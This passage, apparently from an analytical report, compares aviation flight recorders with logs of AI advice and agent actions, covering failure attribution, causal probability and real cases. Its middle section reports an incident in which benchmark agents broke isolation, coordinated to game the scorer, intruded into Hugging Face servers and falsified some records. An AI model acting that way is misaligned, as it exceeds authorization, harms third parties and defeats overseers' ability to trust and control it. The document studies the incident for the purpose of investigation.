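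The BEA also recommended a camera that films the instrument panel, with strict rules to keep the images confidential. Investigators could then see what the pilots had in front of them instead of calculating it. The BEA noted that investigators had already made many such recommendations over ten years, without much progress.

Such cameras still face opposition. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2025), which advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and includes operators, manufacturers and unions, opposed requiring them on airliners but supported them for commercial helicopters. It worried that recordings would be leaked or sensationalized. It also cited a British study that found that people perform complex tasks worse when monitored, and that images are so persuasive that viewers may not notice when they have misread them. Some committee members have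 an interest in avoiding the cost and scrutiny, but the point about misreading images holds regardless. A viewer could easily take a film of the reply on the nurse's screen as proof that she had read it.

### Replies that record a decision

Where voice radio is poor, as over much of the ocean, controllers and pilots can exchange typed messages through a system called controller–pilot data link communications, and the record includes the pilot's answers. The pilot responds to an instruction, such as a climb to a new altitude, with a standard reply. WILCO ("will comply") accepts the instruction, UNABLE refuses it, and STANDBY means an answer will follow. A pilot who refuses can add a standard reason, such as weather or the aircraft's performance.

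Each exchange therefore contains a very small decision record. The pilot writes it in a few seconds, before the outcome is known, so Brandes's doubt about notes written afterwards does not apply. A dosing assistant could offer the nurse similar buttons under each reply, which would also record refusals that normally leave no trace.

This approach would have limits on a ward. WILCO records the pilot's intention, and only the flight data or radar track can show that the aeroplane climbed. The replies also suit short instructions with one meaning. A nurse who reads a recommendation of 4.0 and sets 3.0 has neither complied nor refused, and if the answer sets out three options, she has nothing definite to accept. A controller needs the pilot's answer to keep other aircraft clear, and will ask again if it does not come. An AI system can work without any information about what its user did, so staff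 would press the buttons only because the hospital insisted, and might soon do so by reflex.

Flight 447 had the equipment for such messages but could not connect with the controllers in Dakar, whose airspace it was approaching. The computer there rejected the first two attempts to log on because it had no flight plan for the aircraft, and the third because the plan lacked the complete registration. The BEA recommended that Brazil and Senegal require equipped aircraft to use the system, to ensure reliable contact and early warning. A working link would have alerted the controller to the loss of altitude.

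### Recordings lost after a safe landing

The voice recorder on flight 447 held just over two hours of sound, which was enough because the crash stopped the recorder. When an aeroplane lands safely, the recorder may keep running, and once its memory is full it records over the oldest sound.

A door panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 over Oregon on 5 January 2024. The crew landed the aeroplane, but the cockpit voice recorder overwrote the audio of the emergency after two hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted at least 14 of its investigations since 2018 that were hindered by overwritten recordings, according to AP News' *Accident investigators push the FAA for better cockpit voice recorders* (2024). Seven of them concerned close calls on runways in early 2023.

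The recordings lost are mainly of events that people survive. These events are valuable to investigators because they reveal a danger before it kills anyone and the witnesses can explain what they did, but nobody can check their memories without the recording. The BEA found, for example, that earlier crews whose speed probes had iced up often described the incidents too vaguely for anyone to realise that the voice recording was worth saving. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews on the A330 and the similar A340 reported nine incidents of unreliable airspeed. After the accident, the airline searched its stored flight data and found six more.

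The NTSB had asked for recorders with 25 hours of memory in 2018, a year after an Air Canada jet nearly hit other aircraft on a taxiway in San Francisco. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) finally adopted that figure for future aircraft on 2 February 2026. It does so in stages, which FlightGlobal's *US FAA finalises 25h CVR mandate with later deadline* sets out:

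| Aircraft | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
| Airliners with 30 or more seats | If built since 16 May 2025, under a law of 2024 |
| 27 tonnes or more, with 29 seats or fewer | If built from 2 February 2027 |
| Under 27 tonnes | If built from 2 February 2029 |

European rules already required 25 hours on new aircraft above 27 tonnes. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to include aircraft already in service. The FAA declined, noting that the 2024 law separately requires existing aircraft to be refitted within six years. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *FAA Adopts 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Requirement for New Aircraft* (2026) gives the deadline as 2030. Much of the present fleet can therefore keep its two-hour recorders for some years. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee has also asked for exceptions where refitting would require extensive changes.

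Several pilots' associations objected to the longer recordings over privacy. The FAA replied that existing protections apply to a recording of any length and that nobody had reported the FAA misusing one. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA considers the safety benefit greater than the privacy concern. Pilots reasonably fear that a 25-hour recorder will capture several days of ordinary conversation along with the few minutes that matter, and hospital staff could have the same fear about a system that stored every question they asked it.

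As a simpler measure in the meantime, the FAA issued an alert in July 2026 advising airline crews and maintenance teams to cut power to the voice recorder after any reportable event (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*). The alert followed an NTSB recommendation that arose from the Alaska Airlines case. The FAA also asked airlines to write the step into their flight, maintenance and dispatch manuals, so that several people are responsible for remembering it.

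An equivalent for AI advice would be a way to preserve the record of a conversation, on both the hospital's and the vendor's systems, as soon as someone reports harm. But an airline usually knows at once that a door panel has blown out, while a family may take months to connect a death with a dose, long after the vendor has deleted its default API logs.

### A black box for robots, and the limits of the comparison

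*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store what the machine sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that without this record, investigators could not discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, nobody could assign responsibility, and the public would be unlikely to trust robots. CSIRO's RAI Black Box develops a similar idea for AI systems in general.

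An ethical black box is essentially a detailed action log, which suits a machine that acts by itself. If the nurse sets the pump instead, the box could help explain the AI's reply, since it could include the stored note about half-strength syringes. But like CSIRO's recorder, it would leave out her reasons. The proposal is modeled on the data recorder, but for advice the voice recorder matters at least as much.

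The logs that AI systems keep today are less standardised than flight recorder data. International standards list what a flight data recorder must store, and the investigators of flight 447 had a document explaining how to decode each parameter. A hospital that uses two AI systems may get two incompatible exports with different fields. Aviation has not fully solved this problem either. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee urged the FAA to adopt the international list for new types of aeroplane but to exempt existing types, because of the work of modifying them. AI developers have less excuse for inconsistent logs, because they can change a log format with a software update.

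Physical protection did much to preserve the recordings from flight 447. Both recorders spent 23 months in the Atlantic, where the wreckage lay 3,900 metres down. The armoured memory unit was the only part of the data recorder that searchers recovered, and its memory board was readable after 36 hours in a drying oven. The voice recorder needed more work. Technicians replaced several broken components, but the first download was a few dozen seconds short, so they reassembled the complete recording from the individual memory chips.

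The aeroplane also carried an unarmoured recorder, which the airline used for routine analysis. Its disk was damaged, and in the only zone likely to hold flight data, just one second in every hundred survived. The investigators learned nothing new from it. Most chat logs have about as little protection against deletion and editing as that disk had against the sea.

Flight recorders and AI logs also differ in who holds them. The recorders from flight 447 went to a public authority, which read them in its own laboratory with technical help from the manufacturers. An AI log usually stays with the company whose product is under suspicion. For smaller aircraft, the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee suggested that the FAA accept flight recording by outside cloud services, provided they were secure, impartial and able to show where the data came from. Hospitals could use a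 similar service for AI logs without waiting for new hardware.

The investigators could also recalculate the crossbars because a flight director applies known rules to a handful of measurements. One missing airspeed reading made the result less precise, but they still got a usable range. Recalculation would be much less useful for a language model. An engineer who reran the model with every input except the stored note about syringes might get 2.0 ml/h where the nurse had read 4.0, and would have no upper or lower limit for the answer.

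## Reconstructing an incident from a log of AI actions

Nobody can recalculate a language model's output as the BEA recalculated the crossbars, so an investigator depends heavily on what the log contains. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a test score shows what an agent achieved, but only the log shows how and why. In logs from a benchmark for airline customer service, for example, they found that faults in the tasks had lowered one measure of the agents' performance by nearly 50%. They are writing about the credibility of tests and don't claim that logs are enough by themselves, but their argument also supports the view that an action log is better evidence than the record of a conversation with someone who then acts unobserved. A break-in in July 2026 tested that view on a very large log.

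### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they began working together on ways to trick the program that would score them. In the course of this, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

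### What the investigators had to work with

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relies mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. The team pieced together the board's 1.2 million raw entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

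Many of the transcripts were millions of *tokens* long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The evidence improved between visits. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way was of little use for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anything. Some of these were already in the first set.

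The investigators also estimated what was missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. A hospital could not run the same check on its nurses' decisions, because it cannot sample decisions that nobody wrote down.

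### What the log established

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but none for the actions in between. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They could then set out the main events, with times given here in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date and approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
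| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal software repository |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic causes an outage; OpenAI investigates and replaces the repository |
| 7 July, 21:00 | The first runs in the transcript set begin |
| 8 July, 23:00 | One agent starts what becomes the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them |
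| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Another gains the ability to run its own code there |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

The investigators relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, which agrees with the agents' transcripts, where their credentials fail at the end of the attack. This agreement is stronger evidence than a second transcript would be, because the agents did not write Hugging Face's records.

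METR also concluded from the log that most of the agents that broke into a site full of datasets while taking a test were mainly looking for information about how the scoring program worked, rather than for the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It judged the scorer to be the primary motive for about 60% and the solutions or runs for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that both were common.

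Many agents also acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent declined to take part and gave its reason in the transcript. Neither record on the ward contains a reason written before the outcome was known, even for a refusal. This is a strong argument for action logs, provided the developer keeps the chain of thought.

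An agent's chain of thought may differ from what drove its behaviour. One known cause is training models on their chains of thought, which can push them to hide their reasoning, but OpenAI tries to avoid this. The investigators also saw no sign that the agents were trying to disguise their reasoning.

The transcripts did not show why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know which. The answer is probably in the records of OpenAI's own systems.

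### Gaps in the record

On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software repository for security reasons, which wiped the messages agents had been leaving there and destroyed part of the early evidence. Some of the agents' computing environments later reset, so most of the transcripts are missing a little agent activity. Some agents also communicated through other channels, which the copy of the board did not capture.

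METR found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. They had a similar doubt about the message board, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any way that mattered.

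An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which was a sensible precaution, but it meant investigators could not rerun the model to test whether the same input would produce the same behaviour.

The log was so large that the investigators had to rely on AI analysts. The analysts' work ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could only spot-check it. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to get a malicious change into a private Hugging Face project by giving it an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

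The investigators worried that such summaries made the agents look better than they should. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was helping to write the account, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case in which the model lied, but they weren't confident they could detect one. They were less sure of their conclusions than they would have been about a simpler incident whose logs people could read for themselves.

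### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It also agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI asked to add about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the agents' use of similar boards in training since May, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

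OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, which paraphrases others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

These terms can be criticised because the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the data and could cut the results. The investigators concede part of this in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they write that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

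In their defence, they took no payment apart from the credits, and they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also state that, except as noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions. When they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. They consider the exercise a strong precedent for METR and others to follow.

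This is a fair defence of the answers to the seven questions. But it doesn't address the questions that the agreement left out, and a court deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would probably ask about its safeguards first. These investigators could ask for more data but, unlike the BEA, could not fetch it themselves.

### Finding the step that mattered

Once investigators know the sequence of events, they still have to work out which event caused the harm. Researchers study a smaller version of this problem, called *failure attribution*. They give an AI model the log of a failed task, usually one that several agents worked on together, and ask it to identify the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

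Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined an error in a failed run as decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

The Who&When collection contains 184 failures from 127 AI systems. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the agent and step responsible for each failure, or just under half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The best accuracy from AI models was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

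Newer results are much better, though the rows below are not strictly comparable. The judges had the correct answer to the failed task in the second and third rows, but not in the last two.

| Study | Logs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Full traces, with the option to rerun | 66.7% | 33.3% |
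| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The middle rows come from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who collected 220 failures along with every input each agent received. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because those logs keep only what the agents wrote. Saved chats often have the same defect. Replay, in which an investigator runs the system again from a suspect step, added only three percentage points to accuracy.

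*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reorganised the log without changing the evidence in it. One AI model turned the log into a map of which agent had reused whose work, and another followed the map backwards from the failure, checking each link against the original text. On the automatically assembled systems, this raised accuracy at naming the correct step from 46.4% to 55.2% with the same model. On the hand-built system, whose logs are more like those of a mature product, the best score has risen from 8.8% in 2025 to 29.3%, so the method still names the wrong step more than twice as often as the right one.

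Which step caused the failure also depends on the definition. When a later component has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the missed check rather than the original mistake. Suppose the hospital had told the nurse to verify every dose. Chen and colleagues' rule would then attribute the failure to the nurse, whereas the rule that Zhang and colleagues use would attribute it to the AI system's reply, because a correct figure there would have prevented the harm. A complete log cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about who was supposed to prevent the error.

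Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures of customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right between 67% and 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on the failures that replay could confirm. They recommend reporting only how far a method beats such a rule. Several published methods still clearly beat it on other collections.

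High scores on a larger collection, Who&When Pro, need similar care. Its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases where the error made the run fail (*ReCast*, 2026), so the cause of each failure is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) treats finding that cause as nearly solved for runs with a single agent. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that inserting an error leaves clues in the wording. For the two systems that record reasoning, a simple classifier that read one step at a time picked out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. A real mistake would not come with such clues, so a high score may not carry over to an actual incident.

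Labels that must name an agent can also miss the real cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 45% of the failures from Who&When's hand-built system ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 72% of the 95 failed runs read in full for the study, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent had acted on it. A safety team could use that finding to add a check without deciding which agent was to blame.

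The Hugging Face incident would be harder to reduce to one step than any of these. The agent that started the main message board did not know that another board had been running for about five hours. If OpenAI had stopped that agent, the others might well have gathered on the earlier board and carried on. So although most of the attack was organised on the main board, starting it may not have been decisive under a test that changes one action and checks whether the failure disappears.

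### How much text one person can read

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break reads 120,000 words, so that is the most text that could have influenced one reader in a shift, however much the AI system wrote. An investigator could read everything the nurse read that night in one working day at most, and in practice in a few minutes.

The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contain far more text. If they averaged only a million tokens each, and a token is about three-quarters of a word (a rough figure for English and rougher for code), the 1,300 transcripts would contain 975 million words. One person reading eight hours a day would need 8,125 days, or more than thirty working years, to read them. If the three investigators had done nothing but read for their six days on site, they would have covered about 2.2 million words, or 0.2% of the total, so they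 had to rely on AI analysts that they knew to be unreliable.

This comparison somewhat favors advice, because it compares more than a thousand agents with one nurse. The action log from the ward has five lines, which is shorter than the conversation it replaces. Action logs become unreadable when agents run for days, or in large numbers, and no person has to follow what they do. The limit also applies only to what the nurse read, so an engineer who wants to know why the model recommended 4.0 ml/h may have far more to read.

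A stronger reply is that this limit doesn't apply to all of an organisation's chats combined. If a thousand nurses each read 3,000 words of AI replies in a shift, the hospital accumulates 3 million words a day, and one reviewer would need 25 days to read them. Some errors can only be found by looking across the whole collection. For example, hundreds of replies might each give a dose that is slightly too high but looks reasonable on its own. A hospital looking for that pattern would need AI analysts too, and would have to check their work.

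For a single death, the inquiry can start with the people who treated the patient. If there were five of them, their chats with the AI system would total at most 600,000 words per shift, which would take five days to read. But they also talked to one another at handover and in the corridor, and the chats would not include those conversations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated mostly on a board that the investigators could copy, so the team could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

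## Tracing an outcome back to a piece of advice

To trace a patient's slowed breathing back to advice an AI system gave a nurse, investigators have to establish what the system wrote, whether the nurse relied on it, and whether the patient's breathing would have slowed anyway. The written record directly shows only what the system wrote.

A person can rely on advice that made no difference, as when the nurse follows the reply but would have found the same 4.0 ml/h in the printed protocol. Advice can also affect the outcome when the person rejects it. The nurse may decide that 4.0 is too high and set 3.5, but if she would have chosen 2.5 without asking, the patient got a larger dose because of the advice.

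### The probability of necessity

Nobody can observe what the nurse would have done without the reply, but investigators can sometimes estimate it from what other nurses do. The standard measure is the *probability of necessity*. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both the cause and the event did occur. In its simplest form it needs two rates. Let p1 be the share of nurses who set 4.0 ml/h after receiving the reply, and p0 the share who would set it without one. Then:

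probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1

If p1 is 30% and p0 is 20%, then 30 of every 100 nurses who receive the reply set 4.0. Twenty of them would have done so anyway, so the reply made the difference for 10 of the 30, or one third. A nurse who set 4.0 would therefore more likely than not have done so without the AI system, even if the hospital has a perfect copy of the exchange. The table applies the formula to other invented rates.

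| Situation | p1 | p0 | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply suggests a dose some nurses would choose anyway | 30% | 20% | 0.33 |
| The same dose, with a more persuasive reply | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |
| The same dose, with a very persuasive reply | 60% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Reply repeats the usual dose | 90% | 80% | 0.11 |
| Reply suggests something strange, and few follow it | 2% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
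| Model commands the pump directly | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |

The result exceeds one half only when p1 is more than twice p0. Some American courts have therefore asked for evidence that an exposure doubled the risk of an illness before accepting that it caused one person's case. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes this in litigation over silicone breast implants. If more than half of nurses would choose a dose without advice, no reply can double that rate, because p1 cannot exceed 100%. So when the advice agrees with common practice, the formula will nearly always give a low figure, however closely the nurse followed the advice.

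By contrast, only 2 nurses in 100 follow the strange reply in the table, but when one does, the reply is very probably the reason. Tian and Pearl distinguish this probability of necessity from the *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that someone who received no advice and did not act would have acted if advised. For the strange reply, that chance is about 2%. An inquiry into one death needs the probability of necessity, while a safety team estimating how many patients a bad reply endangers would care more about sufficiency.

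The 0.99 for a direct command supports the view that action logs are better evidence. However, the 1% in that row is realistic only if hardly anyone would have raised the rate had the model done nothing. The patient would still have been in pain, and someone would have called the nurse. If nurses set 4.0 themselves 20% of the time, the probability falls to 0.80. That is still far above the one third for advice at the same p0, because the pump nearly always carries out a command, while nurses usually don't follow the advice.

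These figures cover only the change of rate, and an inquiry must also connect the rate to the patient's breathing. If there is a 90% chance that the breathing would not have slowed at a lower rate, and the two steps are independent, the probability that the harm would not have happened without the advice is 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.3. Tian and Pearl warn that such measures are too crude for causes that work through several stages, so the product is only a rough guide.

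### Two assumptions and a missing number

The formula requires no *confounding*, meaning that nurses who receive the reply would have been as likely to set 4.0 without it as nurses who don't receive it. This is hard to satisfy because people choose when to ask for advice. A nurse who already intends to raise the rate may consult the AI system for reassurance. If many do, comparing those who asked with those who didn't will exaggerate the effect of the reply. If the nurses who ask are mostly hesitant to raise the rate, the comparison will understate the effect.

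Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how large the error can be. In a trial that assigned the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took it died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not. The formula gives (16 − 14) / 16, or 0.125, which favours the manufacturer. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died and 28 of every 1,000 non-users did, so the drug looks protective.

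Combining the two sets of data reverses both impressions. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 patients without the drug, 28 of the 2,000 patients outside the trial would have died without it. Among those 2,000, 28 patients who did not take the drug died. They account for everyone who would have died without it, so the drug must have killed the two users who died, and the probability of necessity is 1. The hidden reason is that terminally ill patients avoided the drug when they had a choice.

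Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and real data would rarely give such a clear answer. But the example implies that even a well-run trial that randomly assigned nurses to receive AI replies would not by itself settle the case of a nurse who chose to ask.

The formula also assumes that advice never deters someone who would otherwise have acted. This is doubtful on the ward. A reply that recommends 4.0 may also mention the patient's kidneys, which could lead a nurse who was about to set 4.0 to call a doctor instead. If 20 nurses in every 100 would have set 4.0 without the reply, and the reply deterred 5 of them, then only 15 of the 30 who did set it would have done so anyway, and the probability of necessity would be one half instead of one third.

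Without any limit on how many nurses the reply deterred, rates of 30% and 20% are compatible with a probability of anywhere from one third to 1 that the reply made the difference. The formula therefore gives a minimum, as long as there is no confounding. A doubled rate shows that the advice probably made the difference, but a smaller increase does not show that it probably didn't. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which develops better ways to estimate the measure, acknowledges that the assumption about deterrence may fail in practice.

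Even if both assumptions hold, a hospital cannot get p0 from any log of the advice. It could calculate p1 by matching its stored replies with its pump records, but p0 describes what nurses do without a reply. The hospital would have to estimate p0 from doses given before it introduced the AI system, from nights when the system was down, or from a trial. Rerunning the model would not help, because that only shows what the model tends to write.

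A simple change to the software could provide evidence about the individual nurse: it could prompt her to enter the rate she has in mind before it displays its reply. If she entered 2.5 and then set 4.0, it would be hard to argue that she would have set 4.0 anyway. If she entered 4.0 at the start, the reply probably didn't change her decision. Like a pilot's WILCO, the entry would predate the outcome. However, a nurse in a hurry might type any number to get to the answer.

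### A case of bromide poisoning

A real case shows how much people can infer when the conversation is missing. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements.

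Blood tests appeared to show far too much chloride, although his sodium was normal. Bromide is chemically similar to chloride, and high levels of it can cause a false chloride reading. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that he most likely had bromism, or bromide poisoning. The condition was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

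As the patient improved with fluids and an antipsychotic drug, he could explain what he had done. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised that he could find advice only about reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off the antipsychotic before he left, and was still stable two weeks later.

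The doctors had no access to his conversation log. Based on the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They wrote that they would never know for certain what he had read, because each reply is unique and builds on earlier messages. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply included bromide. The reply also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

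Journalists who tried the experiment after the case report appeared got different answers. *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* recounts how a 404 Media reporter asked ChatGPT the same question on 7 August 2025. ChatGPT offered sodium bromide as a substitute in salts such as sodium chloride, then asked the reporter a question. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, published by Ars Technica, describes another attempt, in which ChatGPT listed bromide only as a replacement for chlorine in cleaning and disinfecting, and mentioned hot tubs.

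All three replies mention bromide, which makes the man's account more credible. But they differ on whether to put bromide in food and on whether ChatGPT asked about the user's purpose. Those details matter most in judging whether the reply he received was defective. The journalists probably also used a newer model than he did.

Even without the log, the blood test and his recovery leave little doubt that the bromide made him ill. The evidence that he took it because of ChatGPT is mainly his own account, given while he was recovering from psychosis. But very few people would think of seasoning their food with sodium bromide, so p0 is tiny. As with the strange reply in the table, the probability of necessity can be high even if nearly everyone who read the same text would ignore it.

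The weak point is that he had decided to eliminate chloride before he consulted ChatGPT. He should therefore be compared with other people who are equally determined to do so and are looking for a substitute. Some of them might find bromide on a chemistry website, so p0 is higher for that group, and nobody has measured it. The title's wording, "influenced by", seems about right, because the advice was plausibly a cause but the case report cannot prove it.

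Fault is much harder to judge. According to the case report, the man had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". This wording leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT mentioned cleaning or the doctors were guessing at what its reply had meant. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* attributes the remark about cleaning to the doctors. If ChatGPT did mention cleaning, the man ignored a strong hint that bromide was not food. His question matters too, because a request for something to put on food calls for a warning far more clearly than a general question about chemistry.

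When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. The terms show that OpenAI gave a general warning, but only a record of the conversation could show whether the man saw a specific one beside the word "bromide."

The log might also have changed the conclusion about causation. If its date showed that he ordered the bromide before the conversation, his account would be wrong. If it contained a clear warning that bromide is poisonous, investigators would have to ask why he went ahead and whether another source had persuaded him.

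Later accounts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an article about the same patient, states as fact that ChatGPT suggested the swap. It also says the doctors asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet, but the question in the case report does not mention food. Readers can correct this from the case report, but nobody can check what ChatGPT wrote to the patient.

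### Advice that many sources would give

Bromide is such an unusual seasoning that using it suggests a particular source. A resemblance between an AI system's advice and someone's action is much weaker evidence when many people could have had the same idea. A claim about American trade policy in April 2025 relied on this weaker kind of evidence.

On 2 April President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from dozens of countries. Journalists soon noticed that they could reproduce the rates by dividing the US trade deficit with a country by the value of US imports from it and halving the result. Treasury & Risk's *This is the formula Trump’s team used to calculate tariffs* (2025) gives the figures for China, a deficit of $295 billion on imports of $438 billion. The deficit is about 67% of imports, and half of that, rounded, is the announced 34%. Countries with which the United States had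 a surplus or roughly balanced trade got a flat 10% tariff.

The White House insisted that it had calculated actual trade barriers, and published a formula full of Greek letters. But Roberts (2025) pointed out in *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* that two of the letters stood for 4 and 0.25, which multiply to one. The formula therefore reduces to the deficit divided by imports.

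Roberts's best guess was that the White House had used AI as a shortcut. He quoted a report in The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave versions of the formula, with "remarkable consistency", when users asked for an easy way to fix trade deficits and put the country on "an even playing field". The Verge ran its own test and got similar results.

The people running these tests knew what answer they were looking for, which could have affected their questions. One user's prompt, quoted in Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, told ChatGPT to set a minimum of ten percent. The announced policy had the same minimum, so that part of the match came from the user. ChatGPT's answer also included a caution that the method ignored much of how trade works. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs* added that the match was unsurprising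 because chatbots imitate what people often post online.

The formula may also have come from a person. Newsquawk's *US President Trump reportedly personally selected the formula for determining country-specific tariffs* (2025) reproduces a post by a Washington Post reporter, who wrote that aides had spent weeks on methods that accounted for actual trade barriers, and that Trump personally picked this formula from several options. The reporter could not confirm who had written it, but saw striking similarities to methods that Peter Navarro, a trade hawk, had publicly backed.

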